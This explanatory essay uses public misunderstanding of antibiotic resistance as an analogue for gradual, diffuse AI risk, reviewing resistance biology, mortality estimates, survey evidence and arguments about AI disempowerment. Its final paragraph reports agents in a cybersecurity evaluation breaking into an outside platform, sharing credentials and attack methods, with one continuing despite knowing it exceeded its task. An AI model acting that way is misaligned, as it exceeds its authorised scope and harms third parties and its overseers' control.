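# Public misperception of antibiotic resistance as an analogue for diffuse AI risk

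## How antibiotic resistance arises and what diffuse AI risk means

Antibiotic resistance is the ability of bacteria to survive a drug that used to kill them or stop their growth. The official term, antimicrobial resistance (AMR), also covers viruses, fungi and parasites, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Antimicrobial resistance*. Resistance kills more than a million people a year, but the deaths accumulate gradually and no single act causes them. According to surveys in many countries, most people wrongly think that the patient's body, rather than the bacteria, becomes resistant.

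Some of the harms that researchers fear from artificial intelligence (AI) would similarly build up from many small decisions. The public's response to antibiotic resistance may therefore suggest how it would respond to these harms. Few authors have drawn this comparison explicitly, and whether it holds depends partly on the biology of resistance.

### How bacteria become resistant

A bacterium reproduces by copying its DNA and dividing, and errors in the copying cause mutations. Among billions of cells, a few will have a mutation that makes a particular drug less effective, for instance by changing the protein the drug binds to or by making the cell pump the drug out faster. Other cells carry whole genes for resistance, such as the gene for an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. Many of these genes are far older than medicine, because soil microbes make antibiotics and have long had to survive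 one another's. Resistant bacteria are therefore often present before a patient starts treatment.

Without an antibiotic, a resistant bacterium has no advantage and often grows slightly more slowly than its neighbours. The drug kills those neighbours and leaves their space and food to the resistant cell. This effect is called selection pressure, and *Social dilemma in the excess use of antimicrobials incurring antimicrobial resistance* (Ito, Wada and colleagues, 2022) identifies it as a frequent route to resistance in treated patients. The pressure falls on every bacterium the drug reaches, including harmless ones in the gut, so an antibiotic given for a viral infection favours resistant bacteria without affecting the virus. Such use is common. Ito and colleagues cite figures from the COVID-19 pandemic in which 72% of hospital patients with COVID pneumonia received antibiotics, while only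 8% had a bacterial pneumonia that called for them.

An invented example shows how quickly the resistant share can grow. Suppose an infection consists of a billion bacteria, 1,000 of them resistant. A course of the drug kills 99.99% of the susceptible bacteria and 10% of the resistant ones, leaving about 100,000 susceptible and 900 resistant. The patient feels better, and the immune system would normally clear the rest. But the resistant share has risen from one in a million to nearly one in a hundred. Suppose the survivors then grow back to a billion in the same proportions, in this patient or in the next person infected, and the treatment is repeated twice.

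| Course | Resistant share before | Bacteria left after | Resistant share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001% | about 101,000 | 0.9% |
| Second | 0.9% | about 8.1 million | 98.8% |
| Third | 98.8% | about 889 million | over 99.99% |

Each course multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria by the ratio of their survival rates, here 0.9 / 0.0001 = 9,000. If the ratio starts at one to a million, it rises to 0.009 after the first course, 81 after the second and 729,000 after the third. The first course looks like a complete success and the third like a drug that never worked, although no individual bacterium has changed and the calculation doesn't involve the patient's body. In reality, immune systems clear most infections, resistance comes in degrees, and resistant bacteria can be at a disadvantage once the drug has gone, which lets susceptible strains recover. The same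 shift usually takes many patients and several years.

Resistance can also spread beyond the strain in which it arose. Bacteria pass one another small rings of DNA called plasmids, sometimes across species, so a harmless gut bacterium can pass a resistance gene to a dangerous one. Bacteria also pick up genes from dead cells and from viruses that infect bacteria. When one plasmid carries resistance to several drugs, using any one of them favours resistance to all.

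In the last step, resistance spreads to people who never took the drug. Resistant bacteria travel on hands and hospital equipment, and through food and sewage, so a newborn in intensive care can catch a strain that other people's prescriptions have favoured. Shetty (2026), in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*, says that limited access to clean water and sanitation makes resistance worse, as does indiscriminate antibiotic use. Because microbes will keep evolving whatever anyone does, Fleming Initiative and Google DeepMind's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Tackle Antimicrobial Resistance* treats resistance as a problem that needs continuous management and will probably never be solved.

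### How many people resistance kills

Deaths from antibiotic resistance are hard to count. A cancer patient who dies of a bloodstream infection from a chemotherapy line is counted as a cancer death in the usual statistics. Even with perfect records, the count would depend on what the resistant infection is compared with. Deaths attributable to resistance are those that would not have happened if treatable bacteria had caused the same infection. Deaths associated with resistance include these, along with any others that would not have happened without the infection.

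A study of 41 Asian hospitals illustrates the difference between deaths associated with resistance and deaths attributable to it. Researchers followed nearly 10,000 patients who had caught a bloodstream infection in hospital or pneumonia on a ventilator. *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths*, an August 2026 article from the vaccine alliance Gavi, reports that 37.7% of patients with resistant infections died within 28 days, compared with 30.0% of those with treatable ones. Among 100 patients with resistant infections, about 38 deaths are therefore associated with resistance. On these raw figures, only about 8 are attributable to it, because about 30 of the patients would have died even if their infections had been treatable.

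*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022) estimated that 1.27 million deaths worldwide in 2019 were attributable to resistance and 4.95 million were associated with it. Its successor, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024), revised these figures to 1.20 and 4.94 million, and estimated 1.14 and 4.71 million for 2021. The pandemic probably explains the dip, because distancing and hand hygiene slowed the spread of bacteria, and COVID-19 killed some frail people who might otherwise have died of bacterial infections. WHO was still using the 2021 figures in November 2026. They are easy to misread because the associated deaths include the attributable ones. The AI-generated summary above The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) counts the 4.7 million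 as "others", on top of the million attributable deaths.

All of these totals are modelled estimates. Naghavi and colleagues start from the deaths due to each cause and multiply by a series of fractions: the share involving sepsis (the body's life-threatening reaction to infection), the share from each type of infection, the share caused by each bacterium, and the share attributable to resistance. They used 520 million records, but the data for the first fractions covered only 23 countries. The Asian hospital study suggests that such models may underestimate deaths from resistance. After adjusting for age, underlying illness and severity, its researchers attributed 19.8% of the deaths to resistance, compared with the 10.5% implied by earlier modelling. This does not justify doubling the world total, because the study covered only two severe kinds of hospital infection, and resistance made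 little or no difference to mortality in the high-income hospitals.

Deaths associated with antibiotic resistance rose by only 163,000 between 1990 and 2019. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that the growing share of resistant bacteria would alone have added 675,000 deaths, and a larger and older population about 2.5 million, but better prevention and treatment of sepsis reduced the total by 3.1 million. Among children under five, deaths from resistance fell by more than half from 1990 to 2021. Yet resistance in children's infections increased in every region between 2004 and 2022, as Xinhua's *Antibiotic resistance rising among children worldwide, study warns* (2026) reports from a study of 106,000 samples. Death counts alone can therefore hide rising resistance, because better medical care can offset its effect.

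The most quoted number in the field, 39 million deaths by 2050, comes from a forecast by Naghavi and colleagues. They forecast a total of 39.1 million attributable deaths from 2025 to 2050, with an uncertainty range of 33 to 46 million, and 169 million associated deaths. The yearly attributable toll would reach 1.91 million in 2050. They extended past trends in the share of deaths due to resistance and applied the result to a general forecast of mortality. Most of the growth comes from population size and ageing. When they hold the age structure constant, the death rate falls from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050. The forecast therefore describes a heavy and growing burden but not a collapse of antibiotics, which a method that extends trends would be poorly placed to foresee. An older and much criticised projection, from a British review in the mid-2010s, had 10 million people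 dying every year by 2050.

The same study estimates that better hospital care and access to antibiotics would avert 92 million deaths by 2050, many of them unrelated to resistance. Using fewer antibiotics appears to prevent fewer deaths, at least in the near term. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) compared resistance and antibiotic use across 114 countries and estimated that 10% lower use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths attributable to resistance a year, roughly 3% of the 2021 toll. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence of cause, but if the estimate is roughly right, the benefit of one person using fewer antibiotics is tiny.

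### Diffuse AI risk

Diffuse AI risk means serious harm that builds up from many separate uses and deployments of AI, with no single event or culprit. The literature has several names for it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places it under gradual loss of control and classes it as unintentional and caused by many agents. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the fullest definition in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She writes about existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential to thrive, and distinguishes two ways this could happen.

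On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It eliminates people so that they cannot switch it off, and turns whatever it can reach into paperclips. A single system with a badly chosen goal causes the disaster, which happens at an identifiable time. On the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in different parts of society. These interact, and each one leaves society less able to absorb the next, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the total is not. Antibiotic use is similar, because each course adds little to resistance but many courses together add a lot.

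Her main example is set in 2040. For years people have used AI to produce convincing fakes and personalised propaganda, none of it disastrous in itself, and by now hardly anyone can tell a real document or broadcast from a synthetic one. Surveillance and mass unemployment have worn down trust further. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and governments cannot organise a recovery because their populations no longer believe them. The attack is sudden, but it is so destructive only because of the damage that built up before it.

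Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose the ability to steer the institutions they live under without any single dramatic event. Economies and states, they argue, serve people tolerably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If firms replace employees with AI one position at a time, each because its competitors are doing so, wages shrink as a source of income and tax. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some oil states can ignore theirs. Elections may continue throughout, and no AI system needs to seek power or disobey an instruction for this to happen.

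Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice their loss of influence and stop it. They answer that the pressures spill over from one system to another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on shaping policy and public opinion. Strong economic growth could also hide the loss of influence for a long time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this kind of answer hasty, because he thinks both accounts describe feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as political conflict and organised public resistance. He finds it historically implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition.

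His criticism concerns how the public reacts to a slow harm. These scenarios mostly assume that reaction, and antibiotic resistance could provide evidence about it. The evidence for the two cases is not equal, though. The deaths from resistance are estimates of something that has happened, while Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is a thought experiment and *Gradual Disempowerment* is an argument about incentives. The claim that the damage would be permanent is especially hard to support. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity by pointing to how tightly connected the world now is, with COVID-19 as her example. But the pandemic shows that shocks travel fast, not that recovery fails. The comparison with resistance doesn't require permanent damage, only serious harms that build up from many sources.

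### What an argument from analogy needs

An argument from analogy concludes that one case will turn out like another, whose outcome is known, because the two share certain features. It works only to the extent that those features produced the known outcome. Jedlička calls his own historical analogies "mainly heuristic", which is a sensible default because a likeness can suggest what to look for without predicting anything. Bacteria and AI systems both adapt to the pressures on them, but this matters here only if it affects how people perceive the harm and what they do about it. The long delay between use and harm and the number of people who share the responsibility are more likely to have such an effect, but that still has to be shown. If people misunderstand resistance mainly because the word makes them think of their own bodies, then the delay has little to do with it, and the case gives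 no reason to expect similar confusion about AI.

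## What people believe about antibiotic resistance

Much of the evidence on public beliefs about antibiotic resistance comes from one questionnaire that WHO and a research agency wrote in 2015 and that researchers in several countries have reused. Its best-known result is that 76% of respondents agreed that the patient's body becomes resistant, a belief called the body misconception. The relevance of this result to AI depends on whether respondents really believe it and where they got the idea, so the wording of the questions matters as much as the totals.

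### The 2015 survey

WHO's *Antibiotic Resistance* (2015) reports a survey of 9,772 people, conducted over about a month in 12 countries, two from each of the organisation's six regions: Nigeria, South Africa, Barbados, Mexico, India, Indonesia, Russia, Serbia, Egypt, Sudan, China and Viet Nam. In seven countries, the researchers recruited about 1,000 people per country from online panels. In the other five, where fewer people had internet access, interviewers questioned 500 to 700 people per country in the street. Everyone answered the same 14 multiple-choice questions, one of which asked whether each of eight statements about resistance was true or false.

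| Statement, shortened | Correct answer | Said true | Said false | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance occurs when your body becomes resistant | False | 76% | 12% | 13% |
| Many infections are becoming more resistant | True | 72% | 13% | 16% |
| Infections with resistant bacteria can be very hard to treat | True | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Resistance could make surgery and cancer treatment more dangerous | True | 67% | 11% | 22% |
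| Resistance could affect me or my family | True | 64% | 20% | 17% |
| Resistant bacteria can spread from person to person | True | 44% | 31% | 26% |
| Only people who take antibiotics regularly have a problem | False | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| Resistance is an issue in other countries but not here | False | 19% | 62% | 19% |

More people accepted the false statement about the body than any of the true ones, and only 12% rejected it. A majority accepted it in every country, from 55% in Russia to 86% in Viet Nam. In Russia, another 24% said they didn't know.

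On a separate question about attitudes, 63% of respondents in the full report agreed that they were not at risk of a resistant infection as long as they took their antibiotics correctly. WHO (2015) gave this figure as 66% when it announced the results to the press, and did not explain the difference. The full report's discussion also mistakenly gives the range across countries for this belief as 27% to 89%. Those figures appear earlier in the report for a different statement, that medical experts will solve the problem before it becomes too serious, with which 64% agreed overall.

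Fifty-seven percent also agreed that people like them could not do much to stop resistance. WHO finds this concerning because the problem needs action from everyone. However, the belief is close to true for any one person, since the benefit of a single person using fewer antibiotics is tiny.

The samples seem unrepresentative of each country's adults, although WHO describes them as broadly representative. In WHO's own breakdown, 85% of respondents in India had higher education, and 65% of those in Sudan were between 16 and 24 years old. WHO also warns in the report that its results are estimates, that they do not represent the world or its regions, and that fixed-choice questions limit how far researchers can explore what people understand.

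### The same statement in later surveys

Four later studies put the statement about the body to other groups. *Antibiotic Use and Antibiotic Resistance* (Michaelidou, Karageorgos and Tsioutis, 2020) surveyed 614 people in Cyprus, partly in cafés and shopping centres and partly through social media. *Public Health Literacy, Knowledge, and Awareness Regarding Antibiotic Use and Antimicrobial Resistance* (Muflih, Al-Azzam and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,213 people in Jordan online during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Antibiotic Knowledge, Antibiotic Resistance Knowledge, and Antibiotic Use* (Niyomyart, Chow and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 161 employed adults in Bangkok. *Knowledge and Expectations on Antibiotic Use among Older Adults in Malaysia* (Kong, Islahudin and colleagues, 2019) questioned 402 people aged 60 or over at a hospital in Kuala Lumpur.

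| Survey | Place and year of fieldwork | Said the body becomes resistant | Said only regular users have a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 12 countries, 2015 | 76% | 44% |
| Kong and colleagues | Kuala Lumpur, 2019 | 67.9% | 62.4% |
| Michaelidou and colleagues | Cyprus, 2019–20 | 70.7% | about half |
| Niyomyart and colleagues | Bangkok, 2021 | 70.8% | 40.4% |
| Muflih and colleagues | Jordan, during the pandemic | 85.8% | 57.2% |

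None of these later studies drew a random sample, so the differences between their results mean little. The agreement matters more, since groups as different as Jordanian social media users and elderly hospital visitors in Malaysia all accepted the statement by a wide margin. Michaelidou and colleagues also cite a systematic review in which most survey participants attributed resistance to a change in the human body. But the five similar results all came from the same statement, so any flaw in it affects them all, and they are weaker evidence than if the studies had used different statements.

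Education only partly protects people from this misconception. In both Cyprus and Bangkok, people with more education did better on the resistance questions as a whole. Yet about 80% of the Cypriot respondents were graduates, and most of the sample still accepted the statement about the body. The Jordanian result is stranger, because 28.3% of respondents there worked in the medical field. Even if everyone who did not accept the statement was a medical worker, about half of the medical workers must have accepted it. Perhaps some had jobs that required no knowledge of bacteria, or perhaps people with medical knowledge read the statement more loosely than the researchers intended.

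The same study classed 52% of its respondents as having adequate knowledge of resistance. Such scores usually count correct answers across a set of questions, and a person can score well without knowing that it is bacteria that become resistant. A study can therefore report that the public has "good knowledge" of resistance even when many people misunderstand its mechanism.

### The idea of habituation

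Group discussions reveal more than true-or-false answers about how people think resistance works. For *‘I don’t know if we can really, really change that’*, Essilini, Kivits and colleagues (2020) held nine discussions in France in 2018 and 2019, with 17 parents of young children and 19 retired people. They chose parents and retired people because both groups take more antibiotics than the rest of the population.

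Most of the participants had never heard of antibiotic resistance. When the researchers asked them to explain it, they often drew on their own illnesses or a relative's, and many described what they called "habituation", in which a person who takes too many antibiotics gets used to them and the drugs stop working for that person. One retired participant expected to respond well to antibiotics because few were around when the participant was young. Another thought that people became resistant after taking a certain amount. In a group of parents, someone said that resistance "is not transmitted" because each body reacts differently, and everyone agreed.

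People know from experience that the body gets used to alcohol, caffeine and some painkillers, and that the effect depends on how much a person has had. The belief that the body gets used to antibiotics extends this experience, and it also explains why a drug that worked last time doesn't work now. A patient infected with resistant bacteria has the same experience, and only a laboratory test on the bacteria would show the difference, so ordinary illness doesn't correct the mistake.

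The belief that resistance comes from the total amount of antibiotics entering the body also explains whom the participants blamed. They worried about antibiotics in meat and water, and criticised farmers who give the drugs to animals and people who throw leftover medicine away carelessly. If the total matters, traces in food are dangerous because they add to it. One participant spoke of "those tiny doses that we eat all the time". The participants were right that heavy use on farms contributes to resistance but wrong about how. It does so largely by favouring resistant bacteria that can then reach people.

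According to the summary of the French study, participants did not link the overuse of antibiotics to resistance, but in the detailed results they said that overuse leads to habituation. Both can be right if participants saw the link only within one person's body. They also remembered the slogan of a 2002 national campaign, "antibiotics are not automatic", but took it to mean that doctors were responsible.

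A sample of 36 people, 28 of them women and nearly all from one French city, cannot show how common this way of thinking is, but it also appears in Malaysia. Irawati, Alrasheedy and colleagues (2019), in *Low-income community knowledge, attitudes and perceptions regarding antibiotics and antibiotic resistance*, interviewed 22 residents of a district in Penang. Most said that resistance occurs when the body becomes used to antibiotics. The questions were open, so the residents had to describe resistance in their own words instead of agreeing with a ready-made statement.

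If the idea that the body gets used to antibiotics comes from familiar experiences of tolerance, there is little reason to expect people to make the same mistake about AI. But people may rely on a familiar analogy whenever they cannot see how a harm arises, in which case they would use a different analogy for AI.

### What follows from the misconception

Someone who believes that resistance is the body getting used to a drug (habituation) will see no risk to others in taking an antibiotic for a cold. On this view, only the person who takes the drug can become resistant, and nobody can catch the resistance from them. People who seldom take antibiotics therefore have little to fear, and taking them needlessly is unwise but wrongs no one else.

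This chain of reasoning is a reconstruction. WHO asked about several of its steps but reported only the totals for each question, not how individuals combined their answers. The totals still limit how many people could have given both of two answers. If 76% of people gave one answer and 63% gave another, at least 39% must have given both, because the shares add up to 139%, and at most 63% can have. The same calculation gives limits for the other steps.

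| Further belief | Share who held it | Share who held it together with the body misconception |
|---|---|---|
| I am not at risk if I take my antibiotics correctly | 63% | between 39% and 63% |
| Only regular users have a problem | 44% | between 20% and 44% |
| Resistant bacteria do not spread between people | 31% | between 7% and 31% |

Fewer than a third of respondents, then, can have both accepted the body misconception and denied that resistant bacteria spread. Another 26% didn't know whether they spread, and some of these people may have assumed, without thinking about it, that resistance is a private problem. Even so, far fewer than 76% can have held the complete chain of beliefs. The chain may be more common in some places. In Jordan, Muflih and colleagues found that only 37% said resistant bacteria could pass from person to person.

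The belief that correct use protects the user is more widespread, but it doesn't reliably indicate that someone thinks the body itself becomes resistant. People who know that bacteria become resistant may also think careful use keeps their own bacteria treatable, especially after years of campaigns urging them to take antibiotics correctly. They would be overlooking the resistant strains they can catch from others.

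Many of the 64% of respondents who knew that resistance could affect them or their family could still have thought that only regular users of antibiotics were at risk. Since 65% of respondents had taken antibiotics in the previous six months, many could have counted themselves or their relatives as regular users.

Evidence on what people think they owe others is mixed. In the WHO survey, 88% agreed that everyone needs to take responsibility for using antibiotics responsibly, as did 92.8% in Cyprus. That statement is hard to disagree with, and someone who worries only about habituation could accept it as advice about looking after themselves. In the Penang interviews, where it was less easy to simply agree, only a few people thought they had a responsibility to prevent resistance. Irawati and colleagues attribute this to a lack of concern about the problem, though 22 interviews are only suggestive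 evidence for that.

The French participants did not believe that their own moderation would protect them. They saw resistance as something that other people had done to them. One participant said that you could be careful about your own prescriptions and still not know what was in your food. Another doubted that taking slightly fewer antibiotics would help while farmers were feeding them to animals all the time. So the body misconception can make people confident that being careful keeps them safe, or resigned to being exposed whatever they do. Neither attitude gives them a reason to take fewer antibiotics for the benefit of others.

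### Does the survey statement measure a belief?

The 76% figure comes from responses to the statement "Antibiotic resistance occurs when your body becomes resistant to antibiotics and they no ...". The statement combines a false explanation with a true observation, and respondents had to accept or reject both together. Someone who knew only that antibiotics can become less effective therefore had a reason to answer "true".

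Respondents also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which researchers call acquiescence bias. Michaelidou and colleagues list it among the limitations of their study, and the WHO results show signs of it. Between 70% and 91% of respondents agreed with each of eight proposed remedies for resistance, and regular handwashing was the most popular, at 91%. Yet only 44% said that resistant bacteria can spread from person to person, so at least 47% supported handwashing without accepting an obvious reason why it would help. Many of them probably agreed because it sounded healthy.

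Acquiescence cannot explain the whole result, though. Anyone who answered "true" to everything would have agreed that resistance is an issue in other countries but not at home, and only 19% did. Even if all of them answered without thought and are excluded, 70% of the remaining respondents accepted the statement about the body. It is harder to rule out a milder form of the bias, in which people agree only when they are unsure. But respondents were also unsure about whether resistant bacteria spread, and most did not agree with that statement.

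Some respondents must have been guessing. In Nigeria, only 38% had heard of the term "antibiotic resistance", yet 81% accepted the false statement about what it is. At least 43% of Nigerian respondents therefore accepted a statement about a term they said they had never heard. They can hardly have held a settled belief about it, and probably worked out an answer from the statement's wording. In Indonesia, 84% had heard of the term and 81% accepted the statement, so at least 65% did both. Guessing is a much less likely explanation there, and hearing about antibiotic resistance evidently does not prevent the mistake.

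Some respondents may also have been using "resistant" loosely. A patient who says "my body has become resistant" may mean that the infection no longer responds to treatment, just as people call themselves "contagious" when strictly speaking the virus is. The questionnaire results give this reading some support. Since 72% of respondents also said that many infections are becoming resistant, at least 48% accepted both descriptions, and they may have seen no conflict between them. The Jordanian medical workers could have read the statement in the same way.

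One way to tell loose speech from a real mistake is to look at what else people believe. People who use "the body" as shorthand for the bacteria inside it should readily accept that resistance spreads. The French parents who agreed that resistance is not transmitted, because bodies differ, were clearly not speaking loosely, and neither was the retired participant who credited having taken few antibiotics when young. In the larger surveys, sizeable minorities denied that resistant bacteria spread or thought that only regular users of antibiotics had a problem, which suggests a real mistake in many cases but not all.

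The misconception is therefore real and probably common, but the 76% figure measures how many people agree with a particular statement. Considerably fewer people must have a clear idea that the body becomes resistant and reason from it. A fairer question would ask whether the bacteria or the patient's body becomes resistant, and would also offer "both" and "don't know" as answers.

### Results from 2026

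Survey answers about antibiotic resistance depend heavily on wording. Toska, Kourneta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding antibiotic use and antimicrobial resistance*, surveyed 120 outpatients at a Greek public health centre in early 2024. 75% agreed that antimicrobial resistance is the resistance of microbes to antibiotics, 5% disagreed, and the rest didn't know or didn't answer. This looks like the reverse of the WHO result, but the different wording could explain it even if public understanding hasn't improved.

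There are several reasons not to read it that way. The wording nearly gives away the answer, because the term "antimicrobial resistance" already refers to microbes. The statement is also true, so any tendency to agree would raise the share of correct answers, whereas in the 2015 survey it would have raised the share of wrong ones. Three-quarters of people in each study accepted the definition they were given, although it was false in the 2015 survey and correct in the other study, as one would expect if many respondents had no firm view. The comparison is only suggestive, since the studies took place in different countries and nine years apart.

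Toska and colleagues also included a wrong definition, which only 29.2% accepted. It described antimicrobial resistance as the resistance of humans "to microbes", which sounds more like immunity. Someone who believed that the body gets used to antibiotics could reject this definition without contradicting themselves, so the study gives no estimate of how common that misconception is in Greece.

Its results on contagion are closer to the earlier ones. Only 17.5% said that antimicrobial resistance can pass from person to person, while 49.2% said that it cannot. But the wording may have misled people, because resistance is a property of the bacteria that spread. Toska and colleagues suggest that some wrong answers reflect a misreading of words such as "transmission" and "resistance" rather than a lack of awareness. The sample was also small and came from a single clinic, where 83 of the 203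 people approached declined to take part.

The newest result is a British poll that the charity Medical Research UK published in November 2026 under the headline *Six in 10 adults don't know what AMR is*. The headline doesn't give the sample or the wording of the question, and without them the figure is weak evidence. It also concerns whether people know what AMR is, rather than what they think becomes resistant. In the 2015 survey, only 21% had heard of "AMR", compared with 70% for "antibiotic resistance". People can know that bacteria develop resistance without recognising the abbreviation, or recognise it and still believe that the body gets used to antibiotics.

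### The advice to finish the course

One of the errors WHO counted in its 2015 survey may not be an error. The survey asked whether people should stop taking antibiotics when they feel better or when they have taken all of them as directed. WHO counted the 32% who chose to stop on feeling better as wrong. The share was highest in Sudan, at 62%. WHO reasoned that a full course is necessary to kill all the bacteria, and that stopping early favours strains with some natural resistance.

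In 2017 the infectious disease specialist Martin Llewelyn and colleagues argued in the medical journal BMJ that there was little evidence linking resistance to stopping antibiotics early, and that taking them for longer than necessary increases the risk. They reasoned that many of the resistant bacteria that cause serious infections come from populations that normally live harmlessly on the skin and in the gut, and that each extra day of treatment exposes these populations to selection pressure. Trials have also found that shorter courses cure several common infections as well as longer ones.

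Stopping treatment at will is still not a good idea, despite the dispute. Tuberculosis, for example, requires long treatment with several drugs, and interrupting it can make the tuberculosis bacteria resistant. Patients with other infections may also still need treatment after they feel better. A doctor who prescribes three days instead of seven is acting on evidence about the particular illness, which a patient who stops on the third day usually lacks. But the survey answer no longer separates informed people from uninformed ones, because someone who knew the later research could reasonably have objected to both options.

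The surveys also suggest that public education can teach people the rule about finishing the course without teaching them how resistance works. The rule is one of the best-known facts about antibiotics: 87% gave the approved answer in Cyprus and 81.5% in Jordan. Because 85.8% of the Jordanian respondents also accepted the statement about the body, at least two-thirds of them must have known the rule and got the mechanism wrong. The French participants combined the rule with the misconception. They thought that stopping treatment early could let the disease come back more strongly, and that it was another way for the body to become used to the drug.

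## Three views of what this says about AI

People who accept the survey finding that most of the public misunderstands antibiotic resistance can still disagree about what it implies for AI. One view is that people will also misunderstand and neglect gradual AI harms. Another is that AI differs from resistance in the ways that matter. A third is that experts and institutions decide the outcome whatever the public believes. Most of the arguments for these views come from people who wrote about resistance alone or AI alone, so the link between the two usually has to be reconstructed from their work.

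### Resistance as a warning

Experts have agreed for decades that resistance is dangerous, yet most people misunderstand it and most governments have done little. Gradual harms from AI would be similarly diffuse and are so far less certain, so people are unlikely to take them more seriously than resistance.

Political scientists who study crisis management classify antibiotic resistance as a creeping crisis, a threat that grows over a long time without a clear beginning and gets too little attention for its size. In their account, governments know about the problem but have not responded adequately. WHO adopted a resolution on antimicrobial resistance in 1998, its member states agreed on a global action plan in 2015, and the United Nations held a high-level meeting on the subject in 2016. Yet few countries, rich or poor, have taken strong measures.

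Part of the explanation is that public attention rises during outbreaks and fades when they end. Between 2016 and 2018, Pakistan reported 8,188 cases of typhoid fever, 5,274 of them caused by a strain resistant to most of the drugs doctors normally use. Travellers carried the strain to Britain and the United States. Once health authorities contain an outbreak like this, the problem looks solved, even though bacteria continue to evolve resistance. Doctors, patients, farmers, drug companies and governments also share responsibility, so each can leave the work to the others. Because everyone depends on antibiotics, a serious remedy would require people to give up something that helps them now.

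Governments might neglect antibiotic resistance just as much if every patient knew that bacteria become resistant, rather than the patient's body. A health minister could understand exactly how bacteria evolve and still spend the budget on the latest outbreak.

In *Is Antimicrobial Resistance a Slowly Emerging Disaster?* (2015), Viens and Littmann ask whether resistance counts as a disaster. Official definitions usually describe something sudden or temporary, like a flood, after which life returns to normal. Resistance has no clear start, and if it goes on for decades, people will come to regard it as normal. Viens and Littmann respond by distinguishing disasters that last a long time from those that take a long time to arrive. The disaster would be a "post-antibiotic era", in which common infections and minor injuries could again be fatal. It hasn't arrived, but the conditions that could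 produce it already exist, and a government that waited for it would have few useful options left.

They discuss the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly coming to a boil, which Kasirzadeh also uses for her accumulative hypothesis. The story illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it, since real frogs jump out when the water gets too warm.

Viens and Littmann think treating resistance as a slow disaster would have practical benefits. Disaster planners already know how to cooperate across borders, prepare institutions for the next shock and limit damage they cannot prevent. But people stop listening to officials who declare too many disasters, and those who hear that catastrophe is unavoidable may decide that nothing they do matters. Some of the French participants already felt that way about antibiotics in food. Viens and Littmann therefore allow that the label may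 suit policymakers better than the public. Campaigners who describe AI as a slow disaster would risk causing the same fatalism.

Social Europe's *AI's real danger is what it does well* gives a reason why a slow harm from AI might go unnoticed. An organisation that adopts AI judges itself by its output, and AI keeps that output up, so its figures don't show that staff are losing the ability to do the work without AI. The European Union's AI Act assesses systems one at a time, but this danger comes from dozens of unremarkable systems in the same workplace. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) adds that institutions may be unable to correct such harms by the time they become visible. A minor forum post, *Drifting into failure or directing towards success*, applies the term "creeping crisis" to AI.

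*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, uses COVID-19 to argue in more detail that a slow build-up won't prompt a response. In a "slow takeoff", the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This is still much faster than growth of 3% a year, at which doubling takes more than two decades. People would gain experience with weaker systems, see warning signs and have time to agree that there was a problem. Krakovna argues that COVID-19 offered the same advantages. Governments had dealt with SARS, and Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China. Most still failed to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing, and as late as March 2020 people were dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". In a later note, Krakovna adds that governments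 generally responded faster to the Omicron variant, which gives her some hope that institutions improve with practice.

Her example is better evidence about institutions than about slowness. COVID-19 spread within weeks, so slowness cannot explain the late response to it. Once deaths mounted, governments closed schools and borders, but they have done nothing comparable about antibiotic resistance. *Warning shots* describes a similar change in one person. Its author knew that eating pizza several times a week was unhealthy but changed habits only when a blood test showed high levels of fat. If people act when a danger becomes vivid, their chance of acting in time on AI depends largely on whether there is a vivid warning before the damage is done.

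### Why AI might be different

The case against the comparison rests on four differences: people discuss AI widely, it may change fast, it produces striking incidents, and a few well-known companies make the leading systems. Various authors support individual points, mostly without mentioning resistance. Stewart (2023) does compare the two cases in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, but says resistance gave more reliable feedback, which makes AI look like the harder problem.

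Incidents may be the most important difference between antibiotic resistance and AI risk. Chatham House, a London policy institute, uses the term "focusing events" for rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm, change political leaders' calculations and can overcome the vetoes that normally block new rules. Resistance seldom produces one, because its victims die in many hospitals and their deaths are often recorded under another cause in the usual statistics.

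One candidate from AI is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It has a date, a victim and a company to blame. According to the investigations quoted in *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), the agents used a message board to exchange discoveries, login credentials and methods of attack. One agent reasoned that attacking outside systems went beyond its task but that its peers were doing it, and it continued. Another judged the attack clearly unethical and refused to join.

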